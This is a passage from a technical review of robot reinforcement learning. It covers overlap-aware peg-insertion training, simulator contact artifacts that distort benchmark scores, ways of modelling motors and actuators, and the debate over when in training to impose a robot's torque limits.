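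Tang and colleagues tested each version in 5,000 simulated trials. They counted all successes, and then only those in which the overlap stayed below a limit, the strictest being 0.5 mm. The version that combined filtering and weighting succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on the limit, so about 97% of its successes must have had less than 0.5 mm of overlap. The other three versions succeeded in less than 40% of trials, even with no limit on overlap.

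This addition had a larger effect than the other two. The complete system succeeded in 88.6% of trials. Without its curriculum, which starts some episodes with the peg partly inserted, the success rate was 66.8%. With the best alternative reward, it was 54.2%.

Tang and colleagues report that a rule against overlap raised the success rate even when overlapping successes counted. They don't explain this result, but the reward suggests a reason. It increases as the plug gets closer to its final position, and pressing the plug 1 mm into the rim of the hole brings it 1 mm closer, just as inserting it 1 mm into the hole does. But the plug on the rim can't go any farther, while the plug in the hole can continue to the bottom. Pressing harder on the rim is easier to discover than moving sideways to find the hole, so a policy can settle on pressing and fail to insert the plug, even when the simulator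 counts overlapping successes.

This would also explain why filtering alone did poorly. It leaves the return at full value when parts overlap by 0.9 mm, which is more than the whole clearance. It is harder to explain why weighting alone failed. Perhaps deep overlaps were so common early in training that most returns were close to zero, which gave the policy little information about which movements were better.

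The comparison covers only one type of task, and the 5,000 trials appear to come from repeated tests of a single trained policy for each version, so some of the difference could be due to luck in training. The team also ran no real-robot trials without the update, so the real arm's results show that the complete system transfers, but not how much the overlap check contributed.

### What later assembly work uses

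Later projects also aimed to avoid overlap but used different methods. *AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same group, penalised simulation error in the reward. It also corrected overlap in the parts themselves. Its 100 two-part assemblies came from an existing collection of computer models, most of whose parts overlapped when correctly assembled. The collection's original simulator could handle this, but such parts become violently unstable in PhysX and similar engines, and they would be impossible to assemble in reality. The team moved the surface points of each plug inward to leave a 0.5 mm gap on every side.

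A penalty and clean geometry were not enough for such varied parts. The team's reimplementation of the *IndustReal* method succeeded in 38% of simulated trials on average, with large differences between assemblies. The average rose to 82% when the reward also encouraged the robot to follow demonstration paths. The team produced these paths by simulating the removal of each plug from its socket and reversing the motion, so the parts can follow them, at least in the simulator.

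Another approach is to limit contact force, because the overlap in a soft contact grows with the force. In the earlier example, 40 N produced an overlap of 0.5 mm, and 10 N would produce 0.13 mm. *FORGE* (2024) lets the user set a maximum contact force for the policy, which then searches gently for the hole even when its position estimate is up to 5 mm off. *HydroShear* (2026) penalises the contact force between peg and socket, mainly because an aggressive policy could tear the soft tactile sensors on the robot's fingers.

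Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, changed the reward so that pressing on the rim earns little. Their policy gets a reward for depth, multiplied by

exp(−κ × horizontal error)

where κ sets how strict the rule is. For pegs that are not round, the depth reward is also zero until the peg has turned to nearly the right angle. In simulated tests with a hexagonal peg and 0.1 mm of clearance, a standard reward based on distance to the bottom of the hole left the success rate near zero. The new reward raised it to 98.2%. However, the standard reward also reached 96.5% when training began with a shallower target.

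These results support the idea that rewarding depth too early gets a policy stuck on the rim. Ma and colleagues did not measure overlap, so their results cannot show whether soft contact made this problem worse.

Their policy also receives the forces on the robot's fingertips, which show when the peg is pressing on something. Training varied the friction, the controller's stiffness and the scale of the force readings, so that the policy could not depend on one exact contact response. On a real arm, with pegs of four shapes and a nominal clearance of 0.02 mm, policies with force readings succeeded in 75 of 80 trials, compared with 45 of 80 without them. When the team deliberately gave the policy a wrong hole position, the readings reduced the average peak force from 3.08 to 2.65 N and raised the success rate from 69% to 84%.

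Training across several simulators has a similar purpose, because a trick that depends on one engine's errors may not work in another.

### ConCent: contacts from a real demonstration

All these methods discourage bad contacts without saying which contacts are good. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *ConCent*, take the good ones from a single real demonstration. Their task is a child's shape sorter, in which a robot picks up a 40 mm block and drops it through a 42 mm square hole. (The paper gives the clearance as about 2 mm per side, but these dimensions leave 1 mm.)

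The simulator represents each object as a cluster of small spheres. Kim and colleagues filmed the demonstration with a depth camera and tracked points on the block. They replayed the robot's recorded actions in simulation and compared the simulated block's path with the real one. An evolutionary search then adjusted the spheres near the contacts to bring the two paths closer together. During the insertion, this reduced the simulated block's average position error from 13.1 to 9.1 mm.

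Another replay, with the adjusted shapes, showed which spheres touched at each stage of the task. This list of contacts became the training target. At each stage, the policy earns

exp(−d / σ)

where d is the largest remaining distance between any two spheres that should be touching, and σ sets the scale. Because the formula uses the largest distance, the policy has to achieve every contact on the list and cannot ignore the difficult ones. A robot that forces the block through the rim gains nothing unless this also produces the listed contacts.

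Kim and colleagues tested the insertion stage on the real robot, with the same 20 starting positions for each version.

| Version | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 16 |
| Ordinary insertion reward | 10 |
| Unadjusted shapes | 4 |
| Ordinary reward and unadjusted shapes | 6 |

The benefit over training with neither addition is too large to attribute to chance. The benefit of the contact reward alone is less certain, because the difference between 16 and 10 successes could be chance in a sample of this size. The contact reward did not help with unadjusted shapes; a list of contacts is useful only if the simulated surfaces are in the right places.

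Kim and colleagues say that the method prevents policies from exploiting unrealistic contacts, but the experiment does not test this directly. Without the adjusted shapes, the real block hit the rim and jammed. This could happen because the policy had learned to squeeze the block through a soft simulated rim, or because it had trained with the rim in the wrong place. The remaining error of 9.1 mm is also many times the clearance. They argue that only the block's position relative to the hole has to be accurate, but they do not report the error in that relative position separately.

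*ConCent* also makes part of the non-overlap rule an explicit constraint. Of 512 surface spheres, only the 78 that touched something in the replay remain solid in the simulator. Objects can pass through the rest, but the policy receives a penalty when they do, and severe overlap ends the episode. *ConCent* limits the number of solid spheres mainly for speed. With all 512 spheres solid and 512 or more simulations running in parallel, the contacts overflowed the simulator's fixed memory. The simulator dropped some contacts, and training broke down in all three runs.

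### SimuGuard: false contacts in benchmark scores

Contact errors affect tests as well as training. Researchers compare robot policies on simulated benchmarks that record whether the robot completed each task. Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard to check how often the simulator determined the result. They used it mainly to check a policy called LingBot-VA on RoboTwin 2.0, a 50-task benchmark that runs on PhysX.

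In one episode, the robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

SimuGuard records every physics step and looks for objects that suddenly speed up at a contact. It calls the motion a contact artifact if neither gravity nor the robot, acting directly or through another object, can explain it. It can also replay an episode exactly and change one setting shortly before the error.

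A false overlap between the can and the basket caused the artifacts on the can task. PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm at the start of an artifact, but in the episodes that the team traced, the pieces it reported as overlapping were a median of 15 mm apart. Removing a 21.5 mm overlap in one step requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, which is close to the typical change in the can's velocity, 4.4 m/s.

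Zhou and colleagues traced the false overlap to one number. To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX works with triangles built from their corner points, and it discards any triangle that it considers too thin to use. Version 5.3.1 discards a triangle if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two of its sides in metres. The right-hand side is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm gives 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so the engine discards it although its shape is perfectly good. The left-hand side depends on the fourth power of the size, so small pieces, such as those of a thin basket wall, fall below the threshold easily. The search for the closest points then stops early, and the engine can pick a face on the far side of the wall. It reports the gap plus the thickness of the wall as an overlap.

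PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶. With that value, all 20 false contacts that the team recalculated disappeared, and four real ones remained.

Most artifacts occurred in five tasks that put objects into containers with thin walls. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures did. An artifact in a failed episode did not always cause the failure, and 19 successful episodes also contained artifacts. In some of these, a can flew up and landed back in the basket.

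To estimate the effect on the score, the team replayed these episodes with the robot's recorded actions and a limit on how fast PhysX could push the object out.

| Episodes on the five tasks | Number | Successes as recorded | Successes after replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an artifact | 59 | 19 | 30 |
| Without an artifact | 201 | 197 | 197 |

Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes. Of the 19 successes, 10 became failures. The errors had therefore lowered the score in some episodes and raised it in others, and the overall rate rose only from 83.1% to 87.3%. (The team replayed a sample of 133 episodes without artifacts as a check, and none of their results changed.)

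A replay that turns a success into a failure is weaker evidence than one that turns a failure into a success, because replays repeat the recorded actions even if the object is now somewhere else. If the robot had adjusted its movements after an ejection, those movements no longer match the object's position, and the replay may fail where a live policy would have succeeded.

Repairing the engine avoids this problem, because the policy can respond to what happens. With the lower threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 before, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. The two sets of 100 shared only 83 starting scenes, in which 8 episodes succeeded only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the original. The evidence is firmer for a second policy, HyVLA, which succeeded in 290 of 300 episodes after the repair and 269 before. On 39 other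 tasks, LingBot-VA's results hardly changed.

The repair also changed how the policies compared. In the original audit, HyVLA had a higher success rate than LingBot-VA on the five tasks, 90.0% against 83.1%. In the repaired engine, both succeed about 97 or 98% of the time. The repaired engine, unlike the original, ranked five policies in the same order as tests on a real robot.

These policies encountered the error but did not exploit it. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstration, which has no reward to maximise, failed in the same way. It failed in 22 scenes of the can task, and 16 of those attempts included an ejection. The benchmark skips any scene in which its script fails, so the error also affected which scenes were used to test the policies.

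Episodes with an artifact succeeded 32% of the time, and the others 98%. Training a policy on these tasks by trial and error would therefore probably favour policies that avoid the artifact, perhaps by keeping objects away from the basket's wall, which has no use on a real robot. In a task that rewarded throwing the can a long way, the extra energy from the artifact would be an advantage, and training would favour policies that trigger it.

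Zhou and colleagues found that objects also flew out on RoboDojo, which uses PhysX, as RoboTwin does. With a policy called XR-1, 7 of 40 episodes contained an artifact, and all 7 failed. On the two MuJoCo benchmarks they checked, only 7 of 700 episodes contained an artifact, and no object moved faster than 1.6 m/s. LIBERO, one of the two benchmarks, starts many of its scenes with objects up to 38 mm inside the floor or table, but the objects settle before the robot moves, so this barely affects the scores. On RoboLab, another PhysX benchmark, objects sometimes stuck to an open gripper or passed through it. This error has a different cause, which the team has not fixed.

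SimuGuard's warnings need human checking. Engineers agreed with 37 of 40 warnings on the can task, but fewer than a third of the flagged events they checked on RoboLab and RoboDojo were real.

Changing solver settings is a poor substitute for fixing the cause. In tests with the can placed inside the basket's walls, increasing solver iterations made it fly out roughly twice as fast. In the same tests, limiting the removal speed to 0.1 m/s stopped the ejections. But when the team kept a limit of 1 m/s on for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 90% to 50% on one basket task, which already had few artifacts without the limit.

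## How closely, and when, training should impose the robot's limits

Engineers have to find out a robot's limits before training can impose them. Manufacturers' figures seldom cover friction, delays or a motor's torque at high speed. Research groups have filled these gaps in several ways, but they disagree about how early in training the limits should apply.

### Measuring the motors

The most direct method is to measure each motor's torque at different speeds, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did for the Booster T1 humanoid in *Booster Lab*. On each torque-speed curve, they located the knee point, where torque begins to drop steeply, and used its torque and speed as the joint's limits in simulation. The limits for the robot's knee joint, for example, were 60 N·m and 12.57 rad/s.

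These limits form a rectangle that is safer than the one a robot description file usually gives. The 60 V joint from the section on motor limits has its knee point at 100 N·m and 10 rad/s, and the real motor can reach every point inside the resulting rectangle. However, the simulation excludes speeds between 10 and 20 rad/s, where the motor still delivers some torque.

The Booster Lab team also calculated how much inertia each rotor adds to its joint, which is the rotor's inertia times the square of the gear ratio. A rotor of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 20:1 gearbox adds 0.04 kg·m². The trained policy ran at up to 2 m/s on the robot and recovered from the impact of a 10 kg ball. The team did not train a policy without the measured limits, so we don't know how much those limits contributed.

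### Modelling a slow actuator

A torque-speed curve does not describe how long a torque takes to build up. This delay matters most in hydraulic robots, where a pump has to push fluid into cylinders. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, worked with a four-legged machine that weighs over 300 kg. They predicted each joint's torque one millisecond ahead with

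next torque = a × (target − angle) + (1 − b) × torque − c × speed + impact term

The first term drives the joint toward its target. The second carries most of the present torque over to the next step, so the torque can change only gradually. When b is 0.02, for instance, an old torque takes about 34 milliseconds to halve. The third term models the fluid's resistance. The impact term acts only when the torque and the position error have opposite signs, as happens when a blow forces the leg the wrong way.

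The team fitted the constants to data from 20 seconds of walking, collected with a policy trained without any actuator model. They trained three kinds of neural network on the same data for comparison. For torques above 50 N·m, the formula's average error was 4 to 6% in five test walks, while the best network's was 16 to 24%.

The difference was more serious during reinforcement learning. An untrained policy falls constantly, and the 20 seconds of normal walking contained few comparable impacts. The networks produced unreasonable torques during falls, and training failed. The formula still worked because its structure came from the physics.

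Lee and colleagues compared three policies on the real robot. A torque-control policy, trained as if the actuators delivered every torque immediately, walked at 0.4 m/s but tipped forward at higher speeds. A position-control policy trained with a stiff PD approximation reached 1 m/s, but it vibrated and barely lifted its feet. The policy trained with the actuator model walked smoothly at 1 m/s. All the tests took place on a flat indoor floor, and the safety crane was too slow for faster ones.

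### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Engineers can also search for simulator settings that reproduce a robot's recorded behaviour. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*. They trained a policy with default settings, ran it on the robot and recorded the joint angles, joint speeds and actions. They then used an evolutionary search to adjust eight parameters, two for friction and six for the knee's torque-speed envelope.

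The search compared the overall distribution of these values in simulation and on the robot. A step-by-step comparison would have been difficult because small errors accumulate until the two runs no longer correspond. After one round of fitting, retraining and minor changes to the reward weights, Spot's top speed rose from about 3.8 to 5.2 m/s.

Even then, the real legs swung back more slowly than the simulated ones. Miller and colleagues attribute this to their model leaving out the limits on how Spot distributes power among its motors. *ZEST* later added a limiter of this kind to its simulator.

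In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) held the robot's body fixed in the air, swung all the legs and recorded the joint angles. They needed only about 20 seconds of data and no torque sensors. Their method, PACE, fits four values for each joint (inertia, damping, friction and an offset in the angle reading) and one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 parameters for a robot with 12 joints.

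A policy trained with only the description file could not walk forward on the four-legged ANYmal, and a crane had to catch the robot. When commanded to walk at 1 m/s, the policy trained with PACE and the one trained with the manufacturer's neural-network motor model both walked at about 0.85 m/s. Learned motor models can therefore work well, but the manufacturer's model was probably trained on far more data than Lee and colleagues' networks.

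PACE captures little about the robot's electrical limits because its data come from legs swinging in the air. ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s in reality, where the battery's current reached its 32 A limit. The fit also assumes that the motors' firmware settings stay the same and that temperature has little effect during data collection.

Bjelonic and colleagues did not try to fit every limit. To protect the joint stops, they ran the same software rule in simulation and on the robot. If the policy sets a target beyond the hard stop, the rule changes it to

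new target = target − s × (target − hard stop)

where s rises from 0 at a soft limit to 1 at the hard stop. Suppose the soft limit is 0.8 rad, the stop is at 1.0 rad, the policy's target is 1.4 rad and the stiffness is 50 N·m/rad. At 0.9 rad, the spring pushes toward the stop with 15 N·m instead of 25, and at the stop it no longer pushes at all. In the rest of the range, the policy can still set distant targets to get more torque. Momentum can still carry the joint into its stop.

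### Training with unknown torque errors

Any fitted model will have some errors. The usual precaution is domain randomisation, which varies settings such as mass and friction between training episodes. It covers only errors that the simulator has a setting for. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, instead added errors directly to the joint torques of TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid:

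torque = policy's torque + 50 N·m × tanh(N(s))

N is a small, untrained neural network that receives the robot's state s. The software draws its weights at random at the start of each episode, so the error differs between episodes but depends consistently on the robot's posture and movement within each one. The team trained half of the simulated robots without disturbances, which they found necessary for learning a proper gait.

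All the policies trained this way walked on the real robot, as did two of the three trained with domain randomisation. None of those trained with random forces that ignored the robot's state walked. In simulation, the random-force policies had performed better than the domain-randomised ones with unexpected joint stiffness, so that test was a poor predictor of the hardware results.

In a revised paper with the same title, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) changed other parts of the training. Policies from all three methods then walked on the real robot under normal conditions, so the random forces alone cannot explain the earlier failures. On a soft gym mat, however, all the domain-randomised policies fell, some of the random-force policies succeeded, and all the policies trained with network disturbances stayed up. Each group contained only a few policies.

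Such disturbances teach a policy not to rely on an exact torque, but they represent a motor's limit poorly. If the simulator caps torque at 100 N·m and then adds the disturbance, a command at the limit can produce anything from 50 to 150 N·m at the joint, although the real motor can't exceed 100 N·m. The disturbances also don't imitate a protective stop.

### Training in several simulators

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied the physics engine itself by training one humanoid policy in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time. They then tested it in MuJoCo, which they had not used in training.

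| Training simulator | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | 50.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

In their abstract, Lei and colleagues highlight the improvement of 52.8 percentage points over Isaac Sim alone. The improvement over the best single simulator was only 6.4 points, on a set of 14 motions. They also report that policies trained in several simulators worked on a real Unitree G1, but they give no success rates.

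*PolySim* gives all three simulators the same action clipping and matches their motor models and gains as closely as possible. This makes the simulators compatible, but training then varies the contact physics much more than the motor limits. If the shared torque limit is wrong, all three simulators have the same error. The paper proves that a mixture of simulators has a smaller sim-to-real gap, but the proof assumes that reality is closer to some mixture than to any single simulator. That assumption may not hold when the simulators share an error.

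### The argument for leaving limits out at first

All this work aims to make the simulated robot more like the real one. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, June 2026), a position paper on large humanoids, argues that such realism can make learning harder. Most of the team works at Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid.

Reinforcement learning usually begins with random joint targets. These make a light robot stutter, and the stuttering soon turns into small steps. A heavy robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up, so the random targets quickly saturate its motors.

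The argument starts from a formula for choosing a joint's stiffness K:

K = I × ω²

I is the inertia that the joint moves, and ω is the natural frequency of the resulting spring. For a robot of mass m with limbs of length L, the inertia is proportional to mL². Morgenstein and colleagues take ω² to be proportional to 1/L, as it is for a pendulum. Stiffness is then proportional to mL.

If every dimension of the robot grows by a factor c, its mass grows as c³ and its length as c, so

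K ∝ c³ × c = c⁴

They assume that a motor's peak torque grows with its volume, c³, if the gear ratio stays the same. A joint saturates when its position error reaches the peak torque divided by the stiffness:

error at saturation ∝ c³ / c⁴ = 1/c

A robot twice as large needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque, so its joints saturate at half the position error. Doubling the robot's size raises the example joint's stiffness from 50 to 800 N·m/rad and its torque limit from 30 to 240 N·m, so the error at saturation falls from 0.6 to 0.3 rad. If exploration moves the target at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 rad, about 5% of targets saturate the small robot's joint at rest, compared with 32% for the large robot. Lower gains would help the robot learn, but Morgenstein and colleagues say the resulting policies transfer poorly.

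The law describes a simply enlarged robot, but designers of large robots can choose other motors and gear ratios. The comparison also assumes that both robots explore by the same amount in radians. If the action scale follows the 0.25 rule from the section on position and impedance controllers, exploration saturates both robots' actuators equally often but covers only half the angle on the larger robot.

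Part of the difficulty remains outside training, because the torque needed to hold up a limb is also proportional to mL. If a crouch takes 25% of the small robot's available knee torque, it takes 50% of the large robot's. Removing the torque limit in simulation lets the policy train without this shortage, but the real robot still has it.

### Apptronik's remedy

Morgenstein and colleagues propose training in two stages. The first uses a simplified Apollo in Isaac Lab, with low gains and no joint friction, delay, torque limit or speed limit. While the policy learns to walk, a second network learns to predict the robot's next joint angles, body positions and foot contacts.

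The second stage uses a MuJoCo model with the real robot's gains, which the company has checked against the hardware. A new policy earns reward for matching the motion the prediction network describes. It doesn't copy the first policy's actions, because they would produce different torques under the new gains. The team then runs the new policy on Apollo without further training.

Matching a simulator to a robot takes so much work that companies tend to stay with one simulator. The method also lets researchers try ideas in another simulator without repeating that work.

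The paper shows that the approach produced a policy the team could run on Apollo. It reports no success rates, training times or comparison with a policy trained in the MuJoCo model from the start. The central claim, that early limits hinder learning, therefore rests on the scaling argument and the company's experience.

### The argument for limits from the start

A policy trained without actuator limits can learn to depend on torque that the robot can't produce. KAIST Hound ran 2 m/s slower on hardware when training left out the torque-speed envelope, and BlackPanther2 ran slower in simulated tests after training with simpler motor limits. Similarly, the robot fell under Lee and colleagues' torque-control policy because the policy relied on the actuators delivering torque immediately.

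There is also evidence that large robots can learn under realistic limits. Lee and colleagues' robot learned to walk in about 10 hours of training with its slow actuators modelled throughout. It has four legs and hydraulic cylinders, so the scaling law for humanoid motors does not apply directly. TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid, is a closer comparison. Its torque policies output a fraction of each joint's limit, so exploration never commands torque above that limit. Cha and colleagues also transferred policies that output joint targets. TOCABI's 100:1 gearboxes may have made this easier by providing more torque.

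Some designers set tighter limits than the hardware requires because they expect this to help learning. Olsen and Alexis capped Olympus's torque at 10 N·m for walking and 12 N·m for turning in the air, but allowed it the motors' full torque for jumping. They did not report training without the caps. Olympus weighs only 14.5 kg, so its success does not contradict Apptronik's claim about large robots.

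None of this evidence tests the two-stage remedy, because the Hound policy without an envelope went straight to the robot, whereas Apptronik's second policy trains in the validated model first. Both sides therefore want the limits in place before deployment and disagree mainly about when in training to impose them.

The remedy's main risk is that the first stage finds a motion the real robot cannot perform. The second policy then cannot both copy the motion exactly and respect the limits. If it can learn a similar motion that needs less torque, starting from the first stage's motion avoids a difficult search. But if the motion depends on a push twice as strong as the motors can deliver, imitation may keep the policy close to a bad solution. A fair test would train Apollo policies by both methods with the same amount of computation and compare them on the robot.

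Gradual schedules fall between these positions. OmniXtreme added realistic motor limits in its second stage. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* began with a simulated flip that broke the robot's safety limits. The first policy imitated this flip subject only to the joint position limits. The team recorded the resulting motion as the example for the next policy, and gradually tightened the limits on torque, power and landing speed. The final policy performed a front flip on the real robot. Training can therefore start from an impossible motion and still produce a feasible one, at least when the designers let later policies move away from the original.

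### Limits as explicit constraints

The simulator can also let the policy exceed a limit and make each violation costly. Constrained reinforcement learning states this as a problem with two parts:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r] while E[Σ γᵗ c] ≤ ε

Here r is the reward, c measures violation, γ is a factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and ε is the permitted total violation. E means the average over many episodes. Designers use ε to set the permitted amount of violation directly, so they do not have to balance it against the other rewards as they would a penalty weight.

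If c is the excess torque, one violation of 50 N·m counts about as much as 50 violations of 1 N·m. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) instead counts how often joints are outside their permitted range. At each step, every joint outside its torque range adds 1 divided by the number of joints, or 1/12 on a 12-joint robot. Six of the paper's 11 constraints on legged robots were of this kind. The other five limited averages of quantities such as foot height, with thresholds in physical units.

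Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, found a simpler way to enforce such constraints. In their method, Constraints as Terminations, a violation has a chance δ of cutting off all future reward:

δ = max over all constraints of p × min(violation / recent worst violation, 1)

A constraint can produce a termination probability δ of at most p. Suppose the torque limit is 30 N·m, the policy commands 36 N·m, the worst recent violation was 12 N·m and p is 0.25. The 6 N·m violation is half the worst recent one, so δ is half of p, or 0.125. The algorithm multiplies the reward at that step and all later ones by 1 − δ, or 0.875, so it doesn't need to end the episode at random. After ten such steps in a row, future rewards are scaled to 26% of their original value. The robot keeps moving, so the policy can learn to recover.

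During training, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 for torque and most other constraints and stayed at 1 for collisions and hard foot impacts. The table shows results averaged over four training runs on a simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot.

| Method | Total reward | Time with a torque violation |
|---|---|---|
| Every constraint at full strength | 0 | – |
| End all reward at any violation | 0 | – |
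| N-P3O, an earlier constrained method | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The first two rows support Apptronik's view that strict limits can prevent learning. But they concern more than 60 constraints that cut off reward, and a torque clip is much milder because the robot can continue after it. CaT policies climbed stairs, a slope and a high platform on the real Solo-12.

Complete termination can still work when designers introduce it gradually. The bicycle robot's training ended an episode at any violation because exceeding the current limit shuts down the real robot. The team began with loose bounds and started half of the episodes partway through the example motion, which gave the policy useful experience before it could perform the whole flip.

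As with penalties, designers have to calculate the cost from the commanded torque, because the applied torque never exceeds the simulator's clip.

*SoloParkour* (2024) refines CaT by taking the square root of each violation before applying CaT's formula. If the recent worst violation is 100 N·m, an excess of 1 N·m produces only 1% of the maximum termination probability under the original rule. The square root raises this to 10%, so small violations still have a noticeable effect after one extreme event.

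*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) presents DeCap, a method that starts penalising a joint before it reaches its limit. In a plotted run, a CaT policy repeatedly but briefly exceeded the upper-body speed limit, while the DeCap policy stayed within it. Starting the penalty at 90% of the limit instead of 70% raised upper-body acceleration violations from 0.10% to 0.16%. Starting it too early also led to more violations, because it disrupted learning.

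In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a simulated legged robot with an arm exceeded its knee torque limit 13.92% of the time without soft constraints and 0.006% with them. The drop is strong evidence that explicit constraints can change what a policy commands. The rate hardly changed on steeper hills.

Low violation rates in simulation may not carry over to the robot. Muraccioli and colleagues' humanoid, for example, broke its torque limits more often on hardware than in simulation. When they put their safety filter between the policy and the motors, the humanoid had no violations in simulation and only joint-speed violations on hardware. Such a filter can also back up a policy trained with explicit constraints.

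### When a hardware limit changes

A firmware update, a hot motor or a new battery can change a limit after training. Suppose a joint's limit was 30 N·m in training and the robot clips any excess torque. The table gives the likely effects of a change, inferred from how each method works.

| Training method | Limit falls to 20 N·m | Limit rises to 45 N·m | Work needed to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in the simulator | Loses torque it may rely on | Commands above 30 N·m have new effects | Retrain with the new cap |
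| Learn freely, then imitate | Same as above | Same as above | Repeat the second stage, if the motion is still possible |
| Explicit constraint | Loses torque for commands between 20 and 30 N·m | Little change, since most commands stay below 30 N·m | Retrain with the new threshold |
| Random torque disturbances | May cope if the loss resembles the disturbances | May cope in the same way | Possibly none for small changes |

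The explicit constraint is safest when a limit rises or is removed, because the policy has learned to stay below the old value. But it does not teach the policy to use less torque when the limit falls. Apptronik's method has an advantage when limits change often, because its first stage does not use them and the motion from that stage can be reused.

A policy could adapt without retraining if it could detect the change. TOCABI's 2026 policy has a network that summarises recent sensor readings and is trained to reconstruct the injected torque errors, so the policy may detect a weak joint from the way the robot moves. Cha and colleagues tested the policy with heavier feet, extra batteries and a soft floor, but not with a reduced torque limit.
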